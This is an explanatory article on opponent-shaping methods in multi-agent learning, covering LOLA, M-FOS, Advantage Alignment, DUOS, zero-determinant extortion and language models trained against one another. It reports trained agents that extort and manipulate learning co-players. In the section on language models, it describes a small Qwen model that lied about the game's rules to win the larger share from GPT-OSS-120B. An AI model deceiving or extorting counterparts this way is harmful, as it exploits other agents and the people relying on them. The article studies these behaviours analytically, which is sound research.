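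Correct predictions don't remove the underlying problem, however. In one game, two agents choose numbers $x$ and $y$, and their losses are $(x+y)^2 - 2x$ and $(x+y)^2 - 2y$. Independent learners stop when the numbers add up to 1, and if the numbers are equal, each agent's loss is 0. Under the LOLA rule with a look-ahead rate of 0.1, the sum settles at 1.25 and each agent loses about 0.31, because each has raised its own number expecting the other to reduce its number in response.

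Researchers had suspected that LOLA's false assumption about its co-player caused this "arrogant" behaviour. But Willi and colleagues proved that agents that predict each other correctly can behave the same way, and the networks they trained did. Results in the game of Chicken also cast doubt on this explanation. A variant of LOLA that skips the Taylor approximation makes the same false assumption, yet it swerved at high look-ahead rates.

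### Same behaviour, different parameters

LOLA's update also depends on how the agents parameterise their policies. In the worked example, the parameters were the probabilities themselves. If each probability is instead computed from a parameter $\theta$ using the earlier formula, $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, then at a probability of 0.5 a small change in $\theta$ changes the probability only a quarter as much. The independent gradient for $a$ becomes −0.125. The extra term contains this factor of a quarter three times, so it shrinks more, to 0.014. As a result, $a$ now falls instead of rising, even though the agent's behaviour, its co-player and the nominal look-ahead rate are unchanged.

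Raising the look-ahead rate to 1 would make $a$ rise again. No such simple correction exists for a neural network, because the relation between parameters and behaviour varies from one part of the network to another. In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) set up two networks with different weights but identical behaviour, and a single LOLA update gave them very different policies. LOLA reliably learned tit-for-tat when each agent stored a table of probabilities. It failed with neural networks when the gains from cooperation were small, and it failed in every run when the researchers merely re-encoded the table.

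Their alternative, POLA, measures the size of an update by how much the agent's behaviour changes. Agent 1 replaces its policy $\pi_1$ with

$$\pi_1' = \arg\max_{\pi}\left[\,V_1\big(\pi, \pi_2'(\pi)\big) - \beta\,D(\pi_1 \,\|\, \pi)\,\right]$$

Here $\pi_2'(\pi)$ is the policy that agent 2 would adopt after learning against $\pi$, where its learning also includes a penalty on changes in behaviour. $D$ measures how differently two policies act, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Parameters don't appear in the formula, so two encodings of the same policy lead to the same new policy as long as the maximum is unique.

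Solving this problem exactly is usually infeasible, so POLA approximates the solution with many small gradient steps. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma where the agents remembered every earlier round, POLA agents almost always cooperated with each other and usually defected against a permanent defector, while LOLA agents often learned to defect unconditionally. POLA also did better than LOLA in the Coin Game. When POLA agents inferred the co-player's policy from its moves, they cooperated only slightly less. However, each update requires a lot of simulated play.

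### Looking beyond the next step

LOLA anticipates one update, but a co-player may need dozens before its behaviour changes much. M-FOS, a method from Lu and colleagues, treats the whole learning process as a larger game. Each move in this game is the agent's choice of policy for the next episode, and the reward is its return in that episode. The co-player learns as usual after every episode. An ordinary learning algorithm can then train the agent to maximise its total return over, for example, 100 episodes, without predicting or differentiating the co-player's updates.

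Against an independent learner in the prisoner's dilemma with negative payoffs, M-FOS averaged −0.51 and the learner averaged −2.14. LOLA averaged only −1.30 against the same learner. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner was cooperating, then alternated between defecting and a policy that rewarded cooperation poorly. The learner updated too slowly to adapt, so it earned less than the −2 it could have guaranteed by always defecting.

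Lu and colleagues also trained M-FOS against a co-player that saw each new policy in advance and calculated its best reply. M-FOS still averaged −0.71. It had learned a form of extortion, in which the co-player's best reply is to cooperate but the extortioner gets most of the gain.

The main results also show M-FOS beating LOLA, with a score of −0.73 to LOLA's −2.09, which contradicts the earlier impression that LOLA was hard to exploit. M-FOS learned to exploit LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm, but when trained with a standard policy-gradient method, it scored −1.03, almost level with LOLA's −1.02. For each pairing, the published comparison reports the result from whichever of the two algorithms did better.

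M-FOS agents cooperated and averaged −1.01 when Lu and colleagues trained them against each other. Cooperation required a training schedule that started with independent learners as co-players and gradually replaced them with other M-FOS agents. The cooperating agents were therefore trained differently from the exploiting ones, a contrast that *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping* (2024) also draws.

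### Cheaper shaping

All these methods are expensive. LOLA needs second derivatives, POLA simulates many steps of the co-player's learning, and M-FOS has to explore a space of whole policies. Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found a shortcut. They assume that the co-player chooses each action $b$ in state $s$ with a probability that depends on its expected return $Q_2(s,b)$:

$$\pi_2(b \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q_2(s,b)}}{\sum_{b'} e^{Q_2(s,b')}}$$

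The agent's own behaviour affects the co-player's returns. If cooperating and defecting are equally valuable to the co-player, it cooperates half the time. If the agent then starts to retaliate and this lowers the value of defecting by 1, the co-player cooperates 73% of the time. The agent can estimate this effect from episodes it has already played, without simulating any learning.

In a three-by-three Coin Game, LOQA agents averaged a reward of 0.3 per step with each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate, and lost little to a permanent defector. Training took two hours on one graphics processor, while POLA took eight. LOQA's advantage grew on larger grids, where an agent needs several moves to retaliate. All LOQA runs reached the researchers' strictest standard on grids up to six by six, while POLA and M-FOS never reached it on grids larger than three by three. LOQA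 relies on its assumption about how the co-player chooses, and it works only with a fixed list of actions.

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, simplified the idea further. An action's advantage is the amount by which its expected return exceeds the average for that state. Ordinary policy-gradient learners make actions more likely in proportion to their own advantage, $A^1$. Advantage Alignment uses this instead:

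$$A^*_t = A^1_t + \beta g\left(\sum_{k<t} g^{\,t-k} A^1_k\right) A^2_t$$

The sum measures how well things have gone for the agent so far, with recent steps counting most. $A^2_t$ is the co-player's advantage at the current step, $g$ is the discount factor, and $\beta$ reflects how strongly the co-player responds to differences in return. If things have gone well for the agent, the extra term favours actions that help the co-player and discourages those that hurt it. If they have gone badly, the term has the opposite effect, and the agent learns to withhold help and do harm.

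In the shared prisoner's dilemma, this arithmetic leads to tit-for-tat. Suppose that both agents still choose at random, so each averages 2 per round, and let $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.9$. Cooperating lowers the agent's own advantage by 1 and raises its co-player's by 3. Counting only the previous round, the net preference for cooperating is $3 \times 0.81\,A^1 - 1$, where $A^1$ is the agent's advantage in that round:

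| Previous round | Agent's advantage | Preference for cooperating |
|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | +1 | +1.43 |
| **Only the co-player cooperated** | +2 | +3.86 |
| **Both defected** | −1 | −3.43 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | −2 | −5.86 |

The agent learns to cooperate exactly when its co-player has just cooperated. Duque and colleagues' trained agents also came close to tit-for-tat. Although the methods were derived differently, the researchers proved that LOLA's extra term, under certain conditions, is a sum of products of the two agents' advantages, like the one in their own method. They also proved that LOQA's term differs from theirs only by a scaling factor.

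The formula takes little enough computation to use in larger environments. Duque and colleagues tested it in a seven-agent version of Harvest from Melting Pot, where five copies of the trained agent shared the orchard with two exploiters. On a scale where random play scores 0 and a baseline trained to exploit scores 1, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 and no other method exceeded 0.94. Following the rules of an earlier contest, the researchers reported the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may have done worse. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the version for more than two agents, which sums the extra term over all co-players. Researchers have also applied the method to language models, which a later section covers.

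### Discovering the rule instead of deriving it

LOLA, POLA, LOQA and Advantage Alignment all need information about the co-player whenever they update. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removed this requirement by using a neural network to discover the update rule. In its method, DUOS, the agent plays a 20-round match, and the network then adjusts the agent's probability of cooperating in each situation. The network's inputs are the agent's payoff table, how often each situation arose in the match, what both players did and what the agent earned. It never receives the co-player's parameters, rewards or learning rule.

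The researchers trained the network by simulating lifetimes of 100 matches, each starting from a random policy, and rewarding rules that earned a high return over the lifetime. At first, 40% of co-players were copies, 40% were independent learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. Later the researchers added opponents trained specifically to exploit the current rule.

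They then held tournaments in five games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the payoffs were 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for a lone defector and 0 for a lone cooperator. DUOS averaged 2.18 and came first of nine entrants. LOLA, which had to infer its co-players' policies, came second with 1.96. DUOS won despite losing six of its eight pairings, much as tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments without outscoring any opponent head-to-head.

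| | DUOS's rank | Trained on this game? |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1st of 9 | yes |
| **Matching pennies** | 2nd of 7 | yes |
| **Chicken** | 3rd of 7 | no |
| **Stag Hunt** | 5th of 7 | no |
| **Coin Game** | 3rd of 5 | yes |

Four methods played all five games. On a scale where the best entrant in each game scores 1 and the worst 0, DUOS averaged 0.82. SHAPER, a simplified version of M-FOS introduced in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), averaged 0.71, M-FOS 0.61 and independent learning 0.39. In the Coin Game, though, the discovered rule was ordinary policy-gradient learning, with no sign of shaping.

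Lee and colleagues also left two of the strongest competing methods, Advantage Alignment and LOQA, out of the comparison because they could not reproduce either method's published results in the prisoner's dilemma. Advantage Alignment succeeded in none of six runs, and its code for that experiment is not public. LOQA succeeded in one of three runs with the settings in the LOQA paper and in none of three with those in the released code. It is therefore unclear whether DUOS is better than either method, and both methods' published results in the prisoner's dilemma are now less certain.

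DUOS behaves very differently with different co-players. By the end of a lifetime with an independent learner, DUOS was cooperating in 16% of rounds and the learner in 93%. When DUOS played a copy of itself, mutual cooperation reached nearly 100%, partly because the researchers had credited both copies with the average of their two returns during training. Designers can impose this kind of shared reward only on their own agents.

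### Cooperation or manipulation?

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* defines shaping as acting to manipulate how a co-player learns. The word fits some of the results better than others:

| | Shaper against independent learner | Independent learner's score | Each of two shapers | Mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **LOLA** | −1.28 | −1.54 | −1.04 | −2 |
| **M-FOS** | −0.51 | −2.14 | −1.01 | −2 |
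| **DUOS** | 3.96 | 0.90 | 2.93 | 1 |

LOLA takes the larger share, but the independent learner still does better than it would against another independent learner. M-FOS and DUOS leave the independent learner worse off than permanent mutual defection would. M-FOS also left its partner worse off in the Coin Game. In Lu and colleagues' results, M-FOS earned 44.3 and the ordinary learner −24.6, whereas two ordinary learners earned 4.3 each. The ordinary learner did pick up more coins of its own colour, but its loss doesn't fit the description in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) of M-FOS guiding such a learner "toward socially optimal cooperation" in this game.

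Even the worked example ends with agent 1 exploiting agent 2 if agent 2 remains an independent learner and both agents keep updating in small steps. As agent 2 cooperates more, rewarding it lowers agent 1's own payoff by more, and $a$ starts to fall again. The process settles at $a = 1/3$, $b = 0$ and $q = 0.8$, where agent 1 cooperates just often enough that agent 2 has no reason to change. Agent 1's average payoff is then 3.13, slightly more than under mutual cooperation, while agent 2's is 1, the same as under mutual defection.

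Tit-for-tat gets a co-player to cooperate by rewarding cooperation and punishing defection, and a co-player that fully understood it would still choose to cooperate. Few people would call that manipulation, and a defender of shaping could reply that all reciprocity works by influencing others. Lee and colleagues ran a test that separates the two kinds of influence. They froze DUOS's policy after its first match and let the independent learner keep learning, and the learner then cooperated in only 14% of rounds. Any fixed incentive in that first policy was therefore too weak to explain the learner's cooperation in the original experiment, which came from chasing a policy that kept changing. This kind of influence works only on a learner that can't see where it is being led, and "manipulation" seems the right word for it.

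Learning better only partly protects an agent from exploitation. The co-player that could calculate its best reply to M-FOS avoided the worst losses but still faced extortion. Keeping parameters secret used to help protect learners, because the original LOLA needs its co-player's parameters, but DUOS exploits learners after observing only their moves.

A principal whose agent is at risk could install its own shaper. Two agents that try to extort each other can end up cooperating, as the next section explains, but the tournament suggests that this is far from guaranteed when the shapers come from different designers. M-FOS and SHAPER, both trained to shape independent learners, averaged only 1.42 and 1.35 against each other in the prisoner's dilemma, much closer to the payoff for mutual defection than to the 3 each they could have earned by cooperating.

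## How mutual extortion can lead to cooperation

*Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent* (Press and Dyson, 2012) showed that a fixed policy can extort a co-player without a neural network, remembering only the previous round. Press and Dyson called such policies zero-determinant strategies. Each one enforces a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs, whatever the co-player does. M-FOS agents later found similar policies by themselves (*AI Finds A Way*, 2026).

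### An extortion strategy for the shared game

Suppose a designer wants an agent whose average gain over 1, the payoff for mutual defection, is always three times its co-player's. Let $x$ be the agent's payoff in the last round and $y$ its co-player's, and let $c$ be 1 if the agent cooperated and 0 if it defected. In Press and Dyson's construction, the agent next cooperates with probability

$$c + \phi\left[(x - 1) - 3(y - 1)\right]$$

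The constant $\phi$ has to be small enough to keep all the probabilities between 0 and 1. With $\phi = 0.1$, the results are:

| Last round | $x-1$ | $y-1$ | Change from $c$ | Probability of cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperated** | 2 | 2 | −0.4 | 0.6 |
| **Only the agent cooperated** | −1 | 3 | −1 | 0 |
| **Only the co-player cooperated** | 3 | −1 | +0.6 | 0.6 |
| **Both defected** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

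Over a long game, the changes average out to zero because the agent's rate of cooperation can't rise or fall forever. The average of $(x-1) - 3(y-1)$ is therefore also zero, which is the relation the designer wanted.

In the shared game the rule turns out to be simple: cooperate with probability 0.6 after the co-player cooperated, and never after it defected. If the co-player cooperates in a fraction $q$ of rounds, the agent cooperates in $0.6q$ of them, and the average payoffs are

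$$V_1 = 1 + 3q - 0.6q = 1 + 2.4q, \qquad V_2 = 1 + 3(0.6q) - q = 1 + 0.8q$$

Against a constant cooperator, the agent earns 3.4 and the co-player 1.8. Cooperating is still the co-player's best reply, because $V_2$ rises with $q$. Each time the co-player cooperates, its payoff falls by 1 in that round and rises by $0.6 \times 3 = 1.8$ on average in the next. If it discounts later rewards, cooperating remains its best reply only if the discount factor $g$ exceeds 0.56. A longer memory wouldn't help the co-player, since its average payoff depends only on how often it cooperates.

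The designer could make the agent greedier by lowering the probability that it cooperates after its co-player cooperates, as long as that probability stays above 1/3. At 0.4, the agent would earn 3.6 against a constant cooperator, and the cooperator would earn 1.2. At 1/3, the co-player would earn 1 whatever it did, so it would have no reason to cooperate. At 1, the agent would play tit-for-tat, and both would earn 3.

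### Refusing to give in

A co-player that adjusts its policy only to raise its own score will tend to give in. Press and Dyson simulated ten such co-players against a strategy whose gain was five times theirs, and all ten ended up giving the extortioner the maximum score. A co-player that takes into account that the extortioner might change its policy can instead refuse to cooperate, which in the example lowers its own score by 0.8 per round and the extortioner's by 2.4. Refusing is pointless if the extortioner's policy never changes.

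People often refuse to give in to extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, matched participants with either an extortionate or a generous strategy. The extortioners outscored their human opponents but earned less than the generous strategy did, because people held back from full cooperation. *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma* found that extortion earned more than generosity when the game was long and participants knew they were playing a computer. Resistance can also work against an extortioner that adapts. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, identified "unbending" strategies against which a payoff-maximising extortioner eventually does best by offering a fair split.

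### When two extortioners meet

Two copies of the fixed extortion strategy soon stop cooperating. Each cooperates at 0.6 times the other's previous rate, so even if both start by cooperating, the rate falls to 0.6% after ten rounds. The algebra gives the same result, because each agent's gain over 1 would have to be three times the other's, which is possible only if both gains are zero.

The outcome changes if both agents keep learning. Each now faces a co-player that responds to cooperation, so each can raise its own payoff by cooperating more. Suppose both start from the extortion strategy and follow the gradients of their own long-run payoffs in small, equal steps. At first they almost always defect, so their response to defection changes most, and they become more forgiving. As they cooperate more often, they also become more likely to return cooperation. They end up cooperating every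 time after cooperation and 40% of the time after defection, and each gets a payoff of 3. Neither gains by going back to defection, which would yield only 2.2 against this policy.

Mutual extortion doesn't lead to cooperation from every starting point. If both agents begin with the greedier strategy that cooperates with probability 0.4, they become too forgiving too early. The difference between their responses to cooperation and to defection shrinks to 1/3, and then neither gains by cooperating more. They stall there, each cooperating in about 11% of rounds and earning 1.21.

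Neither agent needs to care about the other or work out that cooperation is in their joint interest. *Performance of Zero-determinant Strategies in Repeated Games without Discounting* (2026) makes the same point about these strategies in general, attributing the cooperation to the opponent's learning rather than to rationality. But an unconditional defector doesn't respond to cooperation, so the process can't start from permanent defection unless something else first makes the agents extortionate.

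### Learning to extort, then to cooperate

Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, proposed that mutual extortion can lead independent learners to cooperate. They studied "learning-aware" agents, which play many episodes against a co-player while it learns and try to maximise their total return over all of them. Their argument has three steps, and they tested each in an iterated prisoner's dilemma with rewards of 1 each for mutual cooperation, 0 each for mutual defection, 2 for a lone defector and −1 for a lone cooperator.

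1. A learning-aware agent learns to extort independent learners, even if it starts as a pure defector. The learned policies closely fitted Press and Dyson's formula, while random policies did not.
2. When two of these extortioners then train against each other, each one's policy gives the other a reason to cooperate more, and both become cooperative.
3. In a group that mixes both kinds of agent, these pressures operate together. Independent learners make it worthwhile to abandon defection for extortion, and other learning-aware agents make it worthwhile to abandon extortion for cooperation.

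Groups that mixed learning-aware agents with independent learners cooperated reliably, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection. Permanent defection isn't an equilibrium in a mixed group, because a defector can do better by rewarding independent learners when they cooperate. This also explains why M-FOS needed a schedule in which copies of itself gradually replaced independent learners.

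These tests used exact gradients. For agents that learn from sampled play, Meulemans and colleagues derived a method called COALA-PG. The difficulty is that a co-player usually learns from a batch of $B$ games played in parallel. An action in one game slightly changes the co-player's next update, which then affects all $B$ games. COALA-PG therefore gives an action in game $b$ the credit

$$\frac{1}{B}\left[R_b^{\text{now}} + \sum_{b'=1}^{B} R_{b'}^{\text{later}}\right]$$

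where $R_b^{\text{now}}$ is the reward still to come in the current episode of that game and $R_{b'}^{\text{later}}$ is the reward from all later episodes of game $b'$. M-FOS's policy-gradient rule lacks the factor $1/B$ on the current episode, so with the batches of 16 used here, it gave immediate reward 16 times too much weight.

In the prisoner's dilemma, agents trained with COALA-PG extorted independent learners and cooperated with one another, without being told which kind of co-player they faced. Independent learners made up 75% of their opponents in training. When the independent learners were left out, the agents defected. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule also defected.

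Meulemans and colleagues then tried a two-agent version of Cleanup on a grid of 20 squares, where each agent can also freeze the other for five steps. Learning-aware agents shared the cleaning more evenly and froze each other less often than agents trained with earlier methods. They left more of the cleaning to independent learners, but the independent learners still earned more than they did alongside agents trained with the earlier methods. Exploitation in Cleanup was therefore less damaging than M-FOS's exploitation of learners in the Coin Game.

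### One agent in both roles

The mixed group still requires a designer to build two kinds of agent, one that updates quickly and one that watches it update. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided this division in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. Their agents adapt by in-context learning, changing their behaviour within an episode based on its history while their parameters stay fixed. Each agent therefore behaves like an independent learner during an episode, and others can extort it. It can also learn to extort others, because training updates its parameters between episodes.

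The agents were sequence models, networks that process the whole history of a game. They played 100-round games of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as in the 2024 experiments. Each agent played half of its games against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the opening move and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The researchers drew each probability at random between 0 and 1. The agents were not told whom they were facing.

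Weis and colleagues trained agents with two algorithms. One was A2C, a standard policy-gradient method for independent learners. The other was a new method called Predictive Policy Improvement (PPI). A PPI agent learns to predict the whole course of a game, including its own actions. Before each move, it uses these predictions to simulate 15 rounds ahead and estimate the return $\hat{Q}(h,a)$ from each action $a$ after history $h$. It then shifts its predicted behaviour $p(a \mid h)$ towards the better actions:

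$$\pi(a \mid h) \propto p(a \mid h)\, e^{\beta \hat{Q}(h,a)}$$

The constant $\beta$ controls the size of the shift. The researchers retrained the prediction model on the resulting games and repeated the cycle 30 times. Across 10 random seeds, both PPI and A2C agents converged to cooperation with other learning agents.

### Testing the explanation in stages

Cooperation alone wouldn't show that mutual extortion caused it. Weis and colleagues therefore separated the process into stages, training new agents for each:

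| Stage | Training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Best reply** | against random fixed strategies only | the agent identified its opponent and adapted to it within an episode |
| **Extortion** | against a frozen agent from the previous stage | the new agent took the larger share of the reward |
| **Mutual extortion** | two extortioners against each other | both became more cooperative, within episodes and over training |

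The results for PPI closely match the proposed explanation. Its extortioners earned about 0.9 per round, which was more than their victims earned but slightly less than the 1 they would have earned from mutual cooperation. A2C's extortioners earned about 1.25, but their irregular play suggested to the researchers that they were using a complex adversarial strategy rather than ordinary extortion.

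A2C also did worse at the last stage. Its extortioners at first moved towards cooperation, but in some of the five runs they later returned to mutual defection, which Weis and colleagues attribute to unstable training. A2C agents did cooperate in the full experiment, where they kept meeting fixed strategies. Having to keep adapting to those strategies may have kept the agents responsive to each other.

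Two further experiments changed the setup, and in both the agents ended in mutual defection. In the first, the learning agents trained only against each other, without the fixed strategies. In the second, the agents still faced varied opponents, but the researchers told each agent at the start whether it faced a learner and, if not, gave it the fixed strategy's exact probabilities.

The second result shows that varied opponents aren't enough to produce cooperation. An agent that knows its opponent's strategy doesn't need to infer it during play, so it can learn one way of playing against fixed strategies and another against learners. Its incentives against learners are then the same as if the fixed strategies weren't there. Only an agent that doesn't know whom it is facing has to adapt to every opponent, which lets other learners influence it.

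### Is this a scalable path?

Weis and colleagues conclude that training ordinary sequence models against varied co-players offers "a scalable path to learning cooperative behaviors". The best argument for this is that the method needs few specialized components. A2C doesn't model the co-player's learning, and large language models already learn in context. But the experiments used a small recurrent network with a hidden state of 128 numbers, in a single two-action game.

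The fixed length of that game is a particular concern because players who know which round is last should defect in it and, reasoning backwards, in every earlier round. Weis and colleagues say that 100 rounds were enough for their small networks to behave roughly as if the game had no end. A larger model could count the rounds, so more capable models might not cooperate as these networks did.

Cooperation also requires the pool to contain strategies that reward it. A mixture of constant cooperators and constant defectors would be varied, but defection is the best reply to both. Strategies that reward cooperation may be rare even among random ones. If a strategy reacts only to its co-player's last move, and its two probabilities of cooperating are drawn at random, cooperating is the best long-run reply in one case out of eight at the payoffs used here. In a negotiation or a market, designers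 could not get a useful range of opponents by drawing five probabilities, so they would have to decide what counts as variety.

Hiding identities may be harder still. Companies that deploy agents will often want to know whose agent they are dealing with, and reputation, which can support cooperation in large groups, depends on agents being identifiable. The experiment suggests that identification during training could remove the pressure that produced cooperation. But it gave agents more information than a name would, so it doesn't show that every kind of identification is harmful.

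#### Unequal power

The agents in these experiments also had the same payoffs, options and way of learning. In the shared game, if one extortioner's policy stays fixed while the other agent learns, the learner ends up cooperating unconditionally, and the extortioner gets 3.4 and the learner 1.8 instead of 3 each. A company that rarely updates its agent could gain this advantage without intending to.

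An experiment with people suggests that other kinds of power matter too. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski, 2016), one participant played 60 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with two partners at once. In some groups, that participant could replace a partner every ten rounds. Of the 29 participants with this power, 13 became extortioners, compared with 1 of the 17 without it. The extortioners earned 27.1 cents per interaction and their partners 16.1, whereas in the other groups with replacement, both sides averaged 22.1. Partners who resisted were usually replaced quickly. Slightly more than half of the participants with the power to replace partners did not extort anyone, but an agent trained only to maximise its return would have no such restraint.

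#### Larger groups

An agent has less influence over others in a larger group. *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* points out that an agent in such a group can punish a defector only by withholding cooperation from everyone. In the five-agent version of the shared game, suppose four agents each cooperate with a probability of 0.6 times the share of their co-players that cooperated in the last round. If the fifth always cooperates, the others settle at a cooperation rate of about 27%, and the fifth earns 0.82 per round, compared with 1 if it always defects. With two agents, always cooperating earned 1.8 against the same response. The level of responsiveness that extorts cooperation from a learner in a pair therefore gives it no reason to cooperate in this group.

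#### Later evidence

No direct replication of the February 2026 experiments seems to have appeared by early December. The closest extension is DUOS, a discovered learning rule from Lee and colleagues, which was trained with a similar mix of co-players. It also exploits independent learners and cooperates with copies, including those from separate training runs. But copies shared a reward in training, so their cooperation is weak evidence for mutual extortion. The tournament also included a reconstruction of COALA-PG trained only to shape learners, which came last in the prisoner's dilemma and cooperated little with copies of itself. This fits the claim that extortioners need to train against one another as well as against learners, but it doesn't test training with a mixed group.

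When Meulemans discussed the 2026 work with VentureBeat, its extension to language models was still a prediction. He said developers could reproduce the effect with standard training algorithms by varying the co-players' prompts, parameters or policies. The agents in the experiment were small recurrent networks, although the article describes them as language models.

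## Language models trained against one another

The networks in these experiments started with random behaviour and learned everything from reward. A language model has already learned from text about fairness, broken promises and tit-for-tat, and its developers have trained it to be helpful. The resulting habits might keep it out of mutual defection, or they might disappear once reward favours other behaviour.

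In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play against copies of themselves. They used open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 4 to 8 billion parameters.

### Multi-agent GRPO

The baseline method, multi-agent GRPO, is independent learning adapted to language models. In ordinary GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a model answers the same prompt several times, and training makes the better-than-average answers more likely. This takes too much compute in a long conversation, because every message creates a new prompt that would need its own set of answers.

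Piche and colleagues compared whole games instead. They ran $K$ complete games from the same random seed, so the agents received the same items and values in each. An agent's advantage at turn $t$ of game $k$ is then

$$A_t^{(k)} = G_t^{(k)} - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{m \neq k} G_t^{(m)}$$

where $G_t$ is the agent's own discounted return from that turn onwards. If three games return 20, 30 and 40, their advantages are −15, 0 and +15.

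### Three games

The first game was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma. A lone defector received 5, and the other payoffs were the same as in the shared game. The prompt called the moves A and B and never named the game, which made it harder for a model to recall a textbook answer.

In the second game, Split No-Comm, two agents divide hats, books and balls. Each type of item is worth 1 or 10 to each agent, and both agents see all the values. They claim items at the same time. If their claims exceed the supply, each gets a share in proportion to its claim.

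Trust-and-Split adds conversation and private information. Two agents divide ten coins, and each privately receives a different rock-paper-scissors hand. A coin is worth 10 to the agent with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each agent sends one message, and then both claim coins. Afterwards both see the hands and claims, so each can tell whether the other lied.

If both agents claim all ten coins, each gets five, worth 50 to the winning hand and 5 to the losing hand. If the agent with the losing hand claims nothing, the other gets 100. Each agent has the losing hand half the time, so the average payoffs per round are:

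| | Co-player gives way when losing | Co-player always claims everything |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent gives way when losing** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Agent always claims everything** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma with a weak temptation to defect. An agent that acts greedily gains 2.5 per round and reduces its co-player's payoff by 25. Against tit-for-tat, cooperation would be worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.1.

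### The drift to greed

Multi-agent GRPO led to greedy play in all three games and all three model families. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model's payoff started above the payoff for mutual defection and fell towards it. In the splitting games, the Qwen models briefly did better than greedy play before becoming greedy, while the Llama and Gemma models went straight to greedy play. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told each other the truth about their hands but still claimed all the coins.

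Greedy agents could also exploit a much larger model. Piche and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a fixed opponent, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, running at low thinking effort. After about 50 training steps, the small model began to take the larger share. One tactic was to misstate the rules. When it held scissors against rock, it claimed that scissors beat rock and that the coins were therefore worth more to it, and GPT-OSS-120B accepted this. In a published example, the larger model's reasoning covered the arithmetic but not the possibility of deception.

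The target might have detected such a crude lie with more thinking effort. Still, the attack required only the ability to play many games against the target. A single run against GPT-5 nano, which is available only through OpenAI's servers, ended in the same kind of exploitation and cost about $300.

### What Advantage Alignment changed

The researchers then trained the Qwen model with Advantage Alignment, the rule that favours helping a co-player after things have gone well and hurting it after they have gone badly. In half the training games, on average, the agent played against a stored earlier version of itself. For comparison in Trust-and-Split, the researchers trained cooperators on the sum of the two agents' rewards.

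| Trust-and-Split pairing | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| **Greedy, greedy** | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| **Cooperator, cooperator** | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| **Cooperator, greedy** | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment, itself** | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| **Advantage Alignment, cooperator** | 44.9 | 37.1 |
| **Advantage Alignment, greedy** | 26.2 | 30.0 |

The Advantage Alignment agents got most of the benefit of cooperation and lost little to greedy opponents. These results are averages over eight training runs, two of which ended in greedy play. If those two runs earned 27.5 in self-play, the other six averaged about 46.

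The failed runs may also explain why the agents seem to exploit cooperators here. If the agents in the two greedy runs took 50.6 and left the cooperator 17.5, the other six runs are almost even, at about 43 for the agent and 44 for the cooperator. In Split No-Comm the gap was wider, 134 to 103, and the same correction narrows it to about 131 to 114, so some exploitation probably remains.

In the prisoner's dilemma, most runs learned something close to tit-for-tat. The DUOS researchers had raised doubts about Advantage Alignment's earlier results in that game after failing to reproduce them. These runs partly answer those doubts, although they used a different model and different code. Prompting an untrained model to play tit-for-tat also worked in the prisoner's dilemma, but it didn't produce robust cooperation in the splitting games.

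In a harder test, the researchers froze an Advantage Alignment agent and trained a new selfish agent against it, as they had done with GPT-OSS-120B. This time the selfish agent learned to cooperate, because cooperation was its best response.

After the Advantage Alignment term was removed, agents became greedy in every run, even when they trained against stored earlier versions of themselves. This result bears on Meulemans's prediction that standard training against varied co-players would be enough for language models to learn cooperation, but it doesn't test the prediction fairly, because earlier versions of a greedy agent offer little variety and may never reward cooperation.

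The method's training formula uses the co-player's advantages, so it requires the co-player's rewards. A developer training copies of its own model can easily get these, but two competing companies would have to share reward data to train their agents together. Once trained, an agent needs only the information a player would normally see. The method may also need retuning for each model. With the settings used for Qwen, all three runs on Olmo 3 broke down and produced malformed text.

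### Shaping a language model's learning

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, October 2025) reported the first opponent shaping between language models. Its method, ShapeLLM, uses the idea behind M-FOS. One agent updates after every 20-round episode, while the other, the shaper, updates only after five episodes and is trained to maximise its total reward across them. The shaper's prompt contains the last round's moves and a running count of each outcome, so it can detect how its co-player is changing.

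Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters, and each answered with a single token. The results in three competitive games were lopsided:

| | Two independent learners | Shaper | Its co-player |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| **Matching pennies** | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| **Chicken** | 2.00 each on average | 2.98 | 1.01 |

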